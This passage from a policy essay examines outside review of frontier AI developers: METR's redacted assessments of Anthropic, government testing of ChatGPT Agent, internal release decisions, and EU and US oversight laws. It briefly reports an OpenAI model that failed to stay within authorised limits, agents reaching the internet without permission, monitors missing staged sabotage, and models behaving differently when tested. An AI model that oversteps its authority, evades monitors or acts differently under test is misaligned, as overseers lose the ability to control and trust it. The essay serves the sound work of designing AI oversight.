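This range helps explain why people could disagree about whether Anthropic had passed a threshold. A comment on the LessWrong walk-through quotes one definition from Anthropic's policy as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, which is less than a doubling. If the pace has tripled, the same share gives a factor of 2.2. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

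Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since the previous risk report. It may have had good reasons, but a threshold gives less protection if the developer can change it as its models get close to it.

### Access, payment and timing

METR saw more information for its November study than for its October review, but it could publish less of the important information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important redactions existed. This helps protect against a misleading summary, but other researchers cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions.

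Anthropic chooses its reviewers. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has had the power to approve the choice and to request an external review, according to the list of changes in Anthropic's policy. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, so it has less reason to please a client than the auditors in Gujarat did. But AI companies give it access and free computing tokens, and it needs them to keep inviting it, which gives them some influence over it.

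The reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after it and covered what Anthropic had in July. By November, the company had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The reviews therefore came too late to act as a check before release, though METR's work led Anthropic to revise documents and may have influenced later decisions.

Government institutes have had a clearer effect on repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI described tests of its ChatGPT Agent by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI found two new security flaws that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session, and the attack worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute received non-public details of how OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse worked, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in them. Some of the reports led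 to repairs.

A working attack is much harder to dispute than a rating of "low", because the developer can reproduce it, fix the flaw and run the attack again. But OpenAI invited these tests and published its own account of them, so the fast repair may not be typical. Developers can also leave findings unused. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK institute's incident with Mythos 5 when it published its August report.

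### Stopping a release from inside

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests by its own staff. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release it and did not, so a developer can hold back a model even without outside control.

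Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar choice in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it gave a limited set of partners access for cyberdefence. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. Deferring the fix would have meant putting the models on sale before the safeguards were ready.

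These decisions show that internal checks can work, but they depend on the people in charge. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, later resigned. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his statement that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that rules alone would not fix their culture. His job gives his view weight, but one departure cannot show how often managers overrule their safety staff. Outsiders can see the releases a company publicly cancels, but not the internal warnings it considered and rejected.

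A company can also loosen its own rules. The third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Flexibility is useful when a rule is badly designed, but the company wants it most when following the rule would be expensive.

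### Who can compel a developer

The EU has the strongest of these powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can impose fines. These powers took effect in August 2026. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk expected the Commission's AI Office to enforce the rules gradually and prioritise some areas. The power to order a withdrawal gives developers a reason to fix problems even if officials rarely use it, as long as they are willing to use it.

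American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state can seek penalties if they don't. It does not require them to get an official's approval before releasing a model. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. A compulsory audit can reveal that a company ignored its own safety rules, but the auditor needs a regulator to act on the finding, as the auditors in Gujarat needed the pollution board.

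Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access", and it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

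| Arrangement | Who chooses the outside reviewer | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic, with its Trust's approval | Anthropic |
| White House accord | The company | The company |
| California's law | No outside review required | The company |
| EU Code and AI Act | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | The developer or the Commission |

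Embedded evaluators could solve the timing problem because they can examine a model while the company is still deciding whether to release it. They could also see evidence that a company would leave out of a report. But without a right to delay a release, they would resemble the NRC staff who objected to letting Davis-Besse run until February. The company could hear their objection and release the model the same day. A modest version of this right would let evaluators delay a release for two weeks and require the company to answer their objection in writing.

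Amodei argued in June that the US government should have the power to block model releases. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic. He thought it would override important parts of state law and make it very hard for federal officials to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have better handled some of the issues Calvin listed. A company that supports a power in principle gives up little if the law makes that power almost impossible to use.

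### The case against compulsory outside review

Few people can do this work. An evaluator has to understand how a frontier model might behave differently when it recognises a test, and most people with that experience work for developers or have recently left them. The EU Code allows for this shortage by excusing a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The exception is realistic, but it leaves models with no outside check if developers do not look hard. Assigning evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat study, would also achieve less if only three or four organisations were qualified.

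One group of qualified evaluators can cover several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. Sharing evaluators makes good use of scarce staff and allows comparisons between companies, but a mistaken assumption at METR would affect all four assessments.

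Confidentiality is harder to dismiss as an excuse. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he replied that publishing what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That could increase the danger METR was worried about. A second evaluator could check METR's work by seeing the same evidence in confidence and publishing whether it agreed. For this to be convincing, Anthropic would have to let someone else choose that evaluator.

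Outside review can also delay useful products and security improvements. If a new model resists attacks better than the one it replaces, users are less safe while they wait for it. A regulator could exempt urgent security fixes and set deadlines for both the reviewer and the developer. A fixed delay for every model would be wasteful, since a small update to a weak model needs less examination than the first model of a more capable generation.

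Developers and reviewers both lack accident data. By the rule of three, even 100 risk assessments with no catastrophe afterwards would rule out only an average risk above about 3% per assessment, and developers publish far fewer than 100 a year. Ratings such as "low" are even harder to test, because almost any outcome is compatible with them.

Developers can make predictions about smaller, more frequent events. Anthropic could publish a forecast of how many times agents will reach the internet without permission over the next six months, and what share of staged sabotage attempts its monitors will miss. An evaluator could choose the staged attempts and count the results. If Anthropic predicted that monitors would miss 5% and they missed 30 out of 100, the company would have to revise its estimate of how often its safeguards fail, without waiting for a catastrophe.
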